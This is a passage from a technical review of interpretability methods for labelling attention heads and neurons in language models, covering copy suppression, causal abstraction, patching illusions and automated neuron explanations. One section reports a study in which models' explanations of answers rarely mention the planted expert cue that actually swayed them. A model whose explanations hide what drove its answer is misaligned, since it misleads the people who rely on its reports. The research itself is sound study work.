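Researchers who studied BERT took the idea of a prior definition further. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, started from four roles and wrote down, for each token in a text, which other tokens a head with that role should attend to:

- A local head attends to tokens within about two positions.
- A syntactic head attends to words that a grammar parser links to the current one.
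- A block head attends to tokens in the same sentence.
- A delimiter head attends to the special markers at the start of the text and between sentences.

For each head and role, they divided the average attention to the listed tokens by the average attention to all tokens. Because a head's attention sums to one, this equals

$$\beta = \frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} a_t,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $S$ is the set of listed tokens and $a_t$ is the attention to token $t$. A head that attends equally to everything scores 1. The team assigned a role only if a statistical test over 1,000 texts showed that the head's mean score was above 3. They did this separately for four language tasks and allowed a head to have several roles.

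The statistical test was worth doing because the scores vary a lot between texts, and a few extreme values can lift a head's average above 3 when the evidence doesn't support it. Most results were clear, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95.

Pande and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after seeing the scores, partly because the average in the same data was about 2.8. This matters less than it would if they had chosen a threshold for a single head, because they applied the same threshold to every head and role, so it couldn't favour a particular label.

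A bigger concern is that the threshold requires little attention to delimiters. In a text of 60 tokens with two delimiters, a head that gives the delimiters 10% of its attention reaches 3 and could qualify as a delimiter head. This may partly explain why about 73% of BERT's heads qualified.

The definitions also failed to separate two of the roles. On average, 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, and the correlation between the two scores was between 0.73 and 0.85. Pande and colleagues explain that grammatically related words are usually close together. A head with both labels may therefore do two things, or one thing that both definitions describe. More text of the same kind would not settle this, but a sentence like "The dog that the neighbours had complained about barked" could, because "dog" and "barked" are far apart. Pande and colleagues' method handles noise well but does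 little to distinguish between overlapping labels, which requires prompts where the two roles would produce different attention patterns.

### From negative name mover to copy suppression

Researchers relabeled head 10.7 in GPT-2 small after looking beyond the original task. The original label, "negative name mover", doesn't explain why training would produce such a head, since it only hurts performance on the indirect object sentences.

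McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 trained on. They concluded that its main role has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers that token's score.

In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This corrects a common error, because earlier layers often wrongly predict that a recent token will repeat. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head lowers the score of "Mary" too. The head looks harmful on the indirect object task only because the early prediction happens to be right.

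The team first looked at the 5% of cases in which removing the head worsened the model's predictions most. These cases account for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of a sample of them, the same token was among the ten strongest predictions before the head, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because these conditions are fairly loose and the sample contained only cases where the head matters a lot.

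The weights allow a stronger test, because it can cover the whole vocabulary rather than tokens someone chose. McDougall and colleagues used them to calculate what the head would write if it attended to each token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head would suppress most. On real text from OpenWebText, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

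They tested the attention half by calculating how strongly predicting one token would make the head attend to each token. For 95.7% of predicted tokens, the head would attend most strongly to an occurrence of the same token.

The match could also occur if the head attends to tokens similar to the current one, as a duplicate token head does. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to turn its results into predictions, so the vector for predicting "love" resembles the vector for reading "love". The team tested this rival label more directly than most studies of attention heads do, by replacing the prediction with the representation of the token as the model reads it. The match became much weaker, so the head responds specifically to predictions.

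### What the 76.9% measures

The best-known result in *Copy Suppression* is that this role explains 76.9% of what head 10.7 does. The researchers calculated this figure using a restricted version of the head that can only suppress copying. It uses only the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicts at that point, and from each it keeps only the part of the output that lowers that token's own score.

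They then compared the model's predictions with the restricted head to its normal predictions. As a baseline, they replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average. They measured both changes with KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $D_{\text{restricted}}$ and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ are the average divergences over OpenWebText,

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 0.769.$$

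If ablation moved the predictions by 0.0100 on average, for instance, the restricted head would leave a difference of about 0.0023. So the 76.9% figure doesn't mean that the head suppresses copying in 76.9% of cases. It also excludes indirect effects through later parts of the model, although the team found that most of the head's effect on the model's errors is direct.

Limiting the tokens that the head can use preserves 95.2% of the effect on its own, so almost all of the effect comes from tokens that the model is already predicting. Limiting only the output preserves 81.1%, so most of what the label fails to explain is in what the head writes. The label explains the largest share of the effect in the cases where the head matters most, reaching 88.1% in the top 1%.

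McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly. The limit on tokens also uses the model's actual predictions on each text, and a stricter version that directly restricted the head's queries recovered less of the effect. The label "mainly suppresses copying" is well supported, but it isn't a complete description of the head.

The new label also implies that the head responds to the prediction of "Mary" in the indirect object task, so removing that prediction should stop it from suppressing her name. The label "negative name mover" did not imply this. McDougall and colleagues report that the name movers entirely control the negative heads on this task, which agrees with the constant opposition that Ahmad and colleagues later measured. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 account for 39% of the recovery after the name movers are ablated.

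When the name movers predict a name, the negative heads attend to it more, which makes them lower its score. The backup heads attend to it less, and they raise the score of names they attend to. Both kinds of head help the model recover, so a researcher who measured only recovery could give them the same label.

The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) connects the head to the "anti-induction" heads found by Olsson and colleagues, which lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these heads were also doing copy suppression, but on predictions made by induction heads instead of name movers, and they report evidence for this in models of several sizes and families.

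### Looking for the role in other training runs

All of these tests concern heads in a model that has finished training. Researchers could also retrain the model with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, and look for the same role. They can't look up the same head number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways to match heads between models. Two heads can have the same function, occupy similar layers, develop at a similar point in training, connect to similar heads or have similar weights.

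Trott tried this with previous token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. The inputs were ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens, he calculated the average attention from a token to the one before it:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1).$$

Trott repeated this at 16 points in training and recorded the highest-scoring head in each model. Strong attention to the previous token consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The layer in which the heads appeared varied more. When he divided the score by a head's attention to the current token, the results about layer changed but those about timing did not.

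Larger models developed the pattern earlier and faster, and their best heads had higher scores. Part of the difference in scores might come from comparing only the best heads. The largest model has 384 heads and the smallest has 24, so its best head would probably score higher even if scores were distributed the same way in both models.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a summary of this work, Trott (2025) emphasises that his measure is purely behavioural. It shows where heads attend, but establishing what they do would require an intervention. His results still make it very unlikely that attention to the previous token is an accident of one training run. But they provide no evidence about whether a particular head in GPT-2 is labelled correctly, because researchers can assign a role that is common in language models to the wrong head.

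Roles may also be more stable than the heads that perform them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the indirect object circuit through the training of several Pythia models and found that the overall algorithm stayed stable while individual components changed. If so, the claim that a model has name movers should generalise better than the claim that head 9.9 is one, even to a later version of the same model.

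### When a label fails outside its task

Someone could object that many of these tests are unfair because a head's role may depend on its inputs. If so, a failure on web text doesn't refute a label that researchers gave the head on sentences about Mary and John. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes this view of roles, and some heads seem to work this way. Head 8.11, for example, copies names much more often in lists that repeat them than in other prompts.

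A failure on other inputs can narrow a label without making it false, but researchers must still be able to use the narrower label to make predictions. "Copies names in lists that repeat them" is a good label for head 8.11, because a researcher can recognise such a list before running the model and then check whether the head copies the names in it. "Copies names in the contexts where it copies names" predicts nothing, because it is true whatever the head does.

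The same applies to the supposed previous token head in Pythia-160M that usually attends elsewhere on ordinary text. Calling it a previous token head "in some contexts" is reasonable only if someone can specify those contexts. Until then, the short label will mislead anyone who uses it to predict what the head does on new text.

When a component gives different results in different contexts, researchers can also broaden its label instead of narrowing it. Head 10.7 looked like a negative name mover on one task, and similar heads looked like anti-induction heads on another. McDougall and colleagues found that in both cases the model is already predicting a token from earlier in the text, so one label based on that condition could replace two labels restricted to their own inputs. The new label is broader than either old one and easier to refute, because it implies that the head should have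 little effect wherever the model's strongest predictions are words that have not yet appeared in the text.

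## Interventions with controls that could show the label wrong

New inputs can distinguish between two labels only if someone finds a sentence for which the labels imply different results. A researcher can instead create such a case by intervening on one component, changing what it carries while keeping the sentence the same. This works best when the label implies a specific new answer. It also needs a matched control, which is an intervention that differs only in the content the label names.

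### Writing the role as a variable

Causal abstraction starts from the role rather than the activations. The researcher writes a small program that solves the task, names a variable for each intermediate step, and specifies which part of the network holds each variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses a definition from Beckers and Halpern (2019). Roughly, the program is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

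The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. For the indirect object task, the program could be:

1. List the names in the sentence.
2. Set $R$ to the name that occurs twice.
3. Output the other name.

The base is the usual sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where $R$ is John and the output is "Mary". The source is "When Alice and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where $R$ is Mary and the output is "Alice". If the program runs on the base with $R$ set to Mary, it discards Mary and outputs "John".

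The researcher now runs the network on the base, replacing the activation that supposedly holds $R$ with the one from the source. An output of "John" fits the claim. "Alice" would suggest that the activation carries the source's answer, and "Mary" that it doesn't carry the repeated name in a form the network uses. If the source were instead "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", its own answer would also be "John", and the swap couldn't show whether the activation carries the repeated name or the answer.

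Over $N$ pairs of base $b_i$ and source $s_i$, the score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,F(b_i;\, h \leftarrow h(s_i)) = P(b_i;\, R \leftarrow R(s_i))\,\big]$$

$F$ is the network's answer, $P$ is the program's, and $h$ is the activation that supposedly holds $R$. If 83 of 100 swaps produce the predicted answer, the accuracy is 0.83. Pairs for which the program predicts no change need care, because a component that does nothing passes any such pair if the network answers the base input correctly.

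Wang and colleagues did almost the same swap, though without writing down this program, when they replaced the subject-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. The table compares their average logit differences (positive when the model prefers "Mary") with the predictions of two versions of the program. One version stores which name is repeated, and the other stores only whether the repeated name came first or second.

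| Repeated name in the source | Its first mention | Logit difference | Prediction if the heads carry the name | Prediction if they carry the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Second | 3.55 | Mary | Mary |
| John | First | −0.99 | Mary | John |
| Random | Second | 2.45 | None | Mary |
| Random | First | −1.96 | None | John |
| Mary | Second | 1.77 | John | Mary |
| Mary | First | −3.16 | John | John |

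The position program predicts the preferred name in all six cases, while the name program is right in two of the four cases where it makes a prediction. Each case is an average over many sentences, so these counts don't give an accuracy for individual swaps. They do show that the natural first choice of variable, "which name is repeated", is wrong for these heads.

Accuracy would also hide the heads' weaker signal about the name. When the repeated name changes from John to Mary and the position stays the same, the logit difference halves. The answer is still "Mary", so the position program would have perfect accuracy.

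### Checking that nothing else matters

Causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) is better at detecting this kind of omission. The hypothesis determines which inputs are interchangeable for each part of the network, and the method replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen interchangeable input. If the hypothesis is right, the network's behaviour should be preserved.

Under the hypothesis that the subject-inhibition heads carry only position, replacing their outputs with those from any other sentence in which the repeated name came second should preserve the logit difference. When the replacement outputs come from a sentence with a random name in the same position, only about 69% of the logit difference remains, so the hypothesis is incomplete. A full causal scrub would make such replacements throughout the network, including in the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

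Vague hypotheses pass causal scrubbing easily. If a hypothesis allows a head's output to depend on every word, the only input that can replace a sentence is the same sentence, so the replacement changes nothing. Any report of a scrubbing score therefore needs to state how much the hypothesis rules out.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, set conditions for a program that describes a whole network. The analyst supplies a function $\alpha$ that translates activations into the program's symbols and a function $\gamma$ that translates them back. Two conditions compare symbols, asking whether the program's steps produce the same symbols as the network's. Two compare final answers after a piece of the program has replaced the matching piece of the network. Each comparison applies both to single steps and to all the steps so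 far. For a single replaced step $i$, the network $t$ and the program step $h_i$ must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,t(x) = t_{>i}\;\gamma_i\; h_i\; \alpha_{i-1}\; t_{<i}(x)\,\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

Reading from right to left, we run the network up to step $i$, translate the result into symbols, perform the program's step, translate back, and let the network finish. $D$ is the distribution of inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error rate. The analyst estimates the actual error rate by counting failures on test inputs.

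Checking the steps together matters because small errors add up. If each of five steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on 10%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a modular addition network by Nanda and colleagues tested steps individually but never cumulatively. Palumbo's team applied their own conditions to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. This standard can't be applied to the indirect object circuit because nobody has a program for all of GPT-2, and the team explicitly excludes circuits for single behaviours.

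### A translation that does the work itself

All these methods need a translation between activations and variables. When researchers swap a head's whole output, they don't have to fit this translation. But a variable might occupy only some directions in a larger activation, and then they have to learn which ones. They use an invertible alignment map $\phi$ to express the activation in new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original ones. Distributed alignment search, a common version of this method, trains a linear $\phi$ so that the swaps have the predicted effect.

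The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map $\phi$ to be linear, but without such a limit the test is useless. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. The assumptions include that the activations still distinguish all the inputs and that some activation can produce each output. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm on it, and compute a new activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

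Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the indirect object task, and reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. The map needed for a perfect score gets simpler as training goes on, but they see no principled way to decide how simple a map must be before its success counts.

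Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem but requires assuming that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Both could be true, because a network can encode a concept without using it, and some of the best examples of non-linear encoding come from small networks trained on a single task. The assumption is reasonable for now, but failing to find a variable with a linear map doesn't show that the variable is absent.

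This result doesn't undermine the comparison of position and name above, because the indirect object team pasted whole head outputs and did not train a map. A trained map needs the same check as a probe, which is to repeat the training on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

### Directions that act through a dormant path

Linear maps can mislead in a different way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching a single direction can change the answer as predicted although the network never uses that direction to produce the answer. For a unit vector $v$, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

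$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (v^\top \text{act}_A - v^\top \text{act}_B)\,v.$$

Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network reads it. The second affects the answer, but is zero on both prompts. So $\text{act}_A = (1, 0)$ and $\text{act}_B = (-1, 0)$. Now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$, and

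$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The patch changes the answer by raising the second coordinate from 0 to 1, although neither prompt had activated that coordinate. The change comes from a difference between the prompts in the unread coordinate. A search that rewards large effects on the answer can easily find diagonal directions like this one.

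On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also used it to find a direction in the residual stream for the same information, and further experiments supported that direction's role. They therefore don't reject the method, but they consider patches inside MLP layers especially prone to the illusion.

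The arithmetic suggests two simple checks. The first is to compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the entire component. Pasting in the whole activation from prompt A gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the second coordinate at zero and the answer unchanged, so a direction with a much bigger effect than the entire component is suspicious. The second check is to remove the unread part from $v$ and patch again, which should make no difference to a real effect. In the example, the patch then does nothing, because only the second coordinate is left and it is equal on both prompts.

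In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that explanations everyone would want to accept can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues had themselves described a second way to see the example, in which the component contains two parts that both carry the variable but normally cancel out, though they think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. The disagreement matters less for role labels, because on either view the component as a whole makes no difference on these prompts, so a label that describes a contribution there would be wrong.

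### Four tests of the same heads

Quirke asks whether several kinds of evidence together are enough to assign a component a role. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and five kinds of problem (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times). The four tests are necessity, decodability, same-prompt repair and cross-prompt transfer. The table shows the results for Qwen on clock times, which looked promising.

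| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the outputs of five selected heads to zero | The right answer loses 1.875 nats; no other kind of problem loses more than 0.486 |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to identify the kind of problem from the selected heads | 77–91% accuracy across Qwen's problems |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the leading head, 0.0, then restore its normal output while the model reads the prompt | Repairs 0.82 of the damage, against 0.06 when restored at the answer instead |
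| Cross-prompt transfer | Paste head 0.0's output from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem | The source problem's answer gains 1.209 nats |

Head 0.0 seems to carry a broad mixture of information about the source prompt, with no sign that it carries addition in particular. In the last row, pasting the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the source's answer by 1.209 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. Quirke also ran a same-computation control, pasting in outputs from problems that used the same operation as the target and differed only in surface form. There the source's answer gained 1.338 nats, a factor of about 3.8, although there was no new operation to transfer. Implausible answers in the wrong format also became more probable.

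In the same-answer control, the source has the same answer as the target but needs a different operation, so an effect suggests that the head transfers an answer. Pasting a prompt's own activation back into it checks that the procedure itself doesn't disrupt the model. Quirke also requires the model's top answer to change, because a small rise in one probability shows only that the patch had some influence.

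Quirke's main table of evidence lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test during prompt reading, and all eight failed to transfer. Four had effects within 0.02 nats of zero, one had an effect of 0.21 in the wrong direction, and three had effects too broad to be specific to the operation. The comparison of 1.209 with 1.338 shows that the experiment found no advantage for the operation. It doesn't show that the control is stronger, because the differences between target and control have no confidence intervals and each kind of problem has only 25 prompts.

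The controls also showed that "arithmetic head" would be the wrong label for head 23.12 in Qwen, even though it dominates the set that Quirke found by screening for damage to arithmetic. On a larger set of problems, ablating the head lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 9.2 percentage points for arithmetic and by as much as 10.0 for another kind of problem, mostly clock times. Restoring the head at the answer repaired all the damage, while restoring it in the prompt repaired 2%. Quirke describes the head as supporting the answer at the point where the model produces it.

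A failure to transfer is informative only if the test would have detected real transfer. Quirke ran two positive controls. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero with the same vector added. The second control used a small transformer trained to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, it developed a compact signal for the operation, and editing that signal changed the answer in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs developed no strong signal, so they couldn't be used to test the method.

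The main experiment requires attention heads to override a clear instruction, but neither control does. The full set of controls also covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. Quirke therefore claims that the four kinds of evidence can give different results, and leaves open whether some untested component performs the operation.

### A control with the labels scrambled

Quirke's controls vary the prompt that supplies the activation, whereas Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, varies the method that found the direction. The study tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. It adds a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert chose a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue made the model pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but the explanations rarely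 mentioned the expert.

The main test is on a direction in the residual stream, but the control would also work for an attention head. Eftekharizadeh compares activations on prompts that differ only in which option the expert names, and fits one vector for each option letter. The direction from option A to option C is the difference between their vectors. If the model uses this direction when it starts its explanation, erasing the part of the activation along it should change how the explanation starts. The results are scaled so that 1 means the model's next-word probabilities moved as far as they would have if the expert had named the other option.

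In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted vectors predicted differences between activations on held-out questions with an $R^2$ of 0.95, so the cue was almost perfectly recoverable. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This was the largest effect in the study, but only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. It was still clearly larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations, so this common control would have made the result look sound.

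Eftekharizadeh then refitted the direction after scrambling the option labels in the training data, changing nothing else in the procedure. The scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The rule, fixed in advance, required a control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its 95% interval, so the result failed. Most of the effect came from the fitting procedure and would have appeared whichever option the expert named. The control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which options occur together in the training pairs.

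A simpler test in the same study resembles Quirke's. Pasting activations from the answering step into the explanation step of Qwen3-1.7B moved the explanation by 0.194. Pasting activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so very little of the movement depended on the cue.

A fixed rule based on each question's identifier divided the study's 2,116 questions into a development set of 202, a selection set of 298 and a test set of 1,616. Eftekharizadeh built the methods on the development set, ran them once on the selection set as a validity check, and analysed the test set once for each model, using samples of 200 to 500 questions. Eftekharizadeh also used the development set to choose the layer, based on how well the cue could be recovered. Choosing the layer where an intervention had the biggest effect would have guaranteed an effect to report.

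Separating the selection set from the test set proved worthwhile in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection set, with an interval that excluded zero, but on the test set the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

This fourth model also produced the only pass. Replacing the activation's component along the direction with its value under the other cue had an effect of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), and doing the same along the scrambled directions produced only 16 to 23% of that effect. But the replacement changed the activation about three times as much along the real direction as along the scrambled ones, and about twelve times as much as along the random ones.

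Two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. If an activation is $(3, 0.5)$, erasing its first coordinate removes 3 and erasing its second removes 0.5. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, a rough correction for this difference would raise the scrambled directions' share to between 40 and 65%, close to or above the 50% limit. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the imbalance without adjusting either. The cue also changes two things at once, since an expert who names a different option no longer agrees with the answer the model has to explain.

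The same audit supports the finding of failure in Llama-3.2-3B. The scrambled edits in that model were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so bigger edits don't explain why the control did so well.

### Function vector heads, writers and cancellers

Sometimes a different set of heads may perform the role that a label assigns. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Induction heads were an early candidate for the mechanism because they continue repeated patterns. Todd and colleagues (2024) found another set of heads by scrambling the answers in the examples, then looking for heads whose average output from intact prompts restored the right answer when inserted. The sum of these outputs is a function vector. Inserting the vector for antonyms into a prompt with no examples can make the model produce antonyms.

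Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads across twelve models. According to Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), they found that function vector heads matter more for learning from a few examples, especially in larger models. An induction head can therefore be correctly labeled without being the main reason a model learns from examples.

Wang divides candidate function vector heads further, into writers that support the right answer and cancellers that suppress it. The tests used three Pythia models and two kinds of hidden rule. In one prompt, for instance, the model sees "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," and should answer "A", because the rule is that pairs with a sum above 7 are labelled A. Wang screened heads on 192 prompts, then assigned roles using 200 pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules. The role depends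 on a head's direct effect as a share of the total effect of changing the rule:

$$d_h = \text{average of}\;\frac{R_{\text{head}} - R_{\text{changed}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{changed}}}$$

$R$ is the model's preference for the right label over the wrong one, and $R_{\text{head}}$ is that preference when only the head's direct contribution comes from the original prompt. If changing the rule moves the preference by 2 nats and restoring one head moves it back by 0.3 nats, that head scores 0.15. A head with a statistically significant effect is a writer if it scores at least 0.05 and a canceller if it scores −0.05 or less.

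Wang then fixed the role assignments and ablated each group on 500 held-out prompts for each combination of model and rule. Removing the cancellers raised the preference for the right answer by 0.13 to 0.29 nats in all six combinations, and removing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the preference by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, but removing both changed almost nothing, so someone who had only ablated both groups together would have concluded that they were irrelevant.

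Testing on held-out prompts removes sampling circularity. Some definitional circularity remains, because "canceller" means little more than a head with the negative score used to select it, and "negative name mover" had much the same problem. The held-out test could still have failed, because the selection measured only each head's direct effect, while the ablation removed whole groups of heads and let later parts of the model respond.

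The behavioural evidence is weaker. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the intact models were right only 55 to 61% of the time with two possible answers, so there was little correct behaviour to suppress. The label "writer" is also less secure. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages on one of the two kinds of rule, accuracy rose by 4.0 to 8.8 points, even though the average preference for the right answer fell.

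The labels do not always hold on other tasks. In the smallest model, removing one group of cancellers lowered the score of the correct word by 1.56 on an antonym task, so the group supported the right answer there, though it still suppressed the right answer on a task about capital cities. Wang concludes that a head's role is specific to a task. That is a fair reading, but "canceller" then describes only the sign of the head's effect and not what the head computes, which might be the same on all these tasks. The candidates also came from Wang's own screen instead of Todd and colleagues' procedure, so nobody yet knows how far the division applies to function vector heads as others select them.

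### Whether transfer is too strict a demand

Quirke's transfer test assumes that a head's role is visible in something it carries from one prompt to another. Some labels imply this. The subject-inhibition heads, for example, supposedly send later heads a signal about position, and pasting in a different signal does redirect the answer, as it should if the label is right. A head that supposedly signals the model to add should pass the same kind of test.

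Other labels don't imply that pasting a component's output elsewhere will transfer an operation. A name mover's role lies in its weights, which turn an attended name into a higher score for that name. Its output on the Mary and John sentence favours "Mary", so pasting that output into a sentence about Alice and Tom would favour "Mary" there too, without transferring the operation of copying. A better test changes the head's input, for instance by making it attend to "John", and checks whether its output then favours "John". Similarly, a head might help add two times together without carrying an instruction to add. Quirke distinguishes recognising a request, selecting a computation and producing an answer, and the transfer test mainly concerns the selection.

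Transfer may fail even for heads that do select an operation, because the target prompt still contains the instruction to subtract, and every other head can still read it. The known task vector in Qwen worked well when the prompt left the task open but had no effect against an explicit instruction. A failed transfer under these conditions is therefore weak evidence that no such signal exists. A fairer test would first remove the instruction from the target prompt, or simultaneously patch all the heads that read it.

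This objection limits what a failed test can refute, but it doesn't restore the evidence that head 0.0 selects addition. The 1.209 nats would have been the best such evidence, and the control rules it out. That label is still possible but unsupported. The label "helps with clock-time problems while the model reads the prompt" passes all four tests, but it is much less specific about what the head does.

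## Labels written by language models, and models whose roles are known

Quirke's tests of eight heads or sets of heads needed carefully matched prompts and controls. Nobody could run such tests by hand for every neuron in a language model, so researchers often have another language model write the labels. (A neuron is a single unit in an MLP's hidden layer, with one activation at each token.) Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 xl, and many later researchers adopted their method.

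### Scoring a label by its predictions

The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron activates strongly, along with the activations, and writes a short explanation, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
2. A language model reads the explanation and some other excerpts, without their activations, and guesses the activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
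3. The score is the correlation between the guesses $\hat a$ and the real activations $a$ over all the tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2\,\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations. This scoring is a better test than researchers applied to most heads when naming them, because the explanation has to predict activations on text that was not used to write it. But it only tests when the neuron activates. Like an attention pattern, the score doesn't show what the component does to the model's output.

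The choice of excerpts also makes the score lenient. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that the score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The label wrongly includes 2001, but this lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the wrong label will almost always score as well as the right one.

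Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers now mostly use classification instead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two such tests, which Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024. In "detection", a model reads the explanation and picks out the excerpts that should activate the neuron or feature. In "fuzzing", it gets excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

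*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a recent example from a model built to have interpretable neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons from the contexts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to sort 20 held-out examples into 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 56.5–66.7% for neurons in three ordinary networks and 50% for guessing. The active examples again favoured strong activations. If the inactive examples are ordinary text, few of them will be near misses like "2001", so this test can miss the same kind of error.

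### Stricter tests of the same labels

Huang and colleagues looked for the errors that simulation misses. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They read each explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron activates on every string the explanation describes and on no others.

To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on 64% of these strings. To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated each neuron. The explanations covered 50% of them. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to part of a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday".

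The literal reading is harsh. It counts any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. So the result refutes a stronger claim than the original one. But someone who reads "days of the week" in a list of 300,000 labels will probably understand it in the stronger sense. The original score doesn't help such a reader choose either, because among these 300 neurons its correlation with accuracy on the new test was −0.1. (All 300 had high scores, which would weaken any correlation.)

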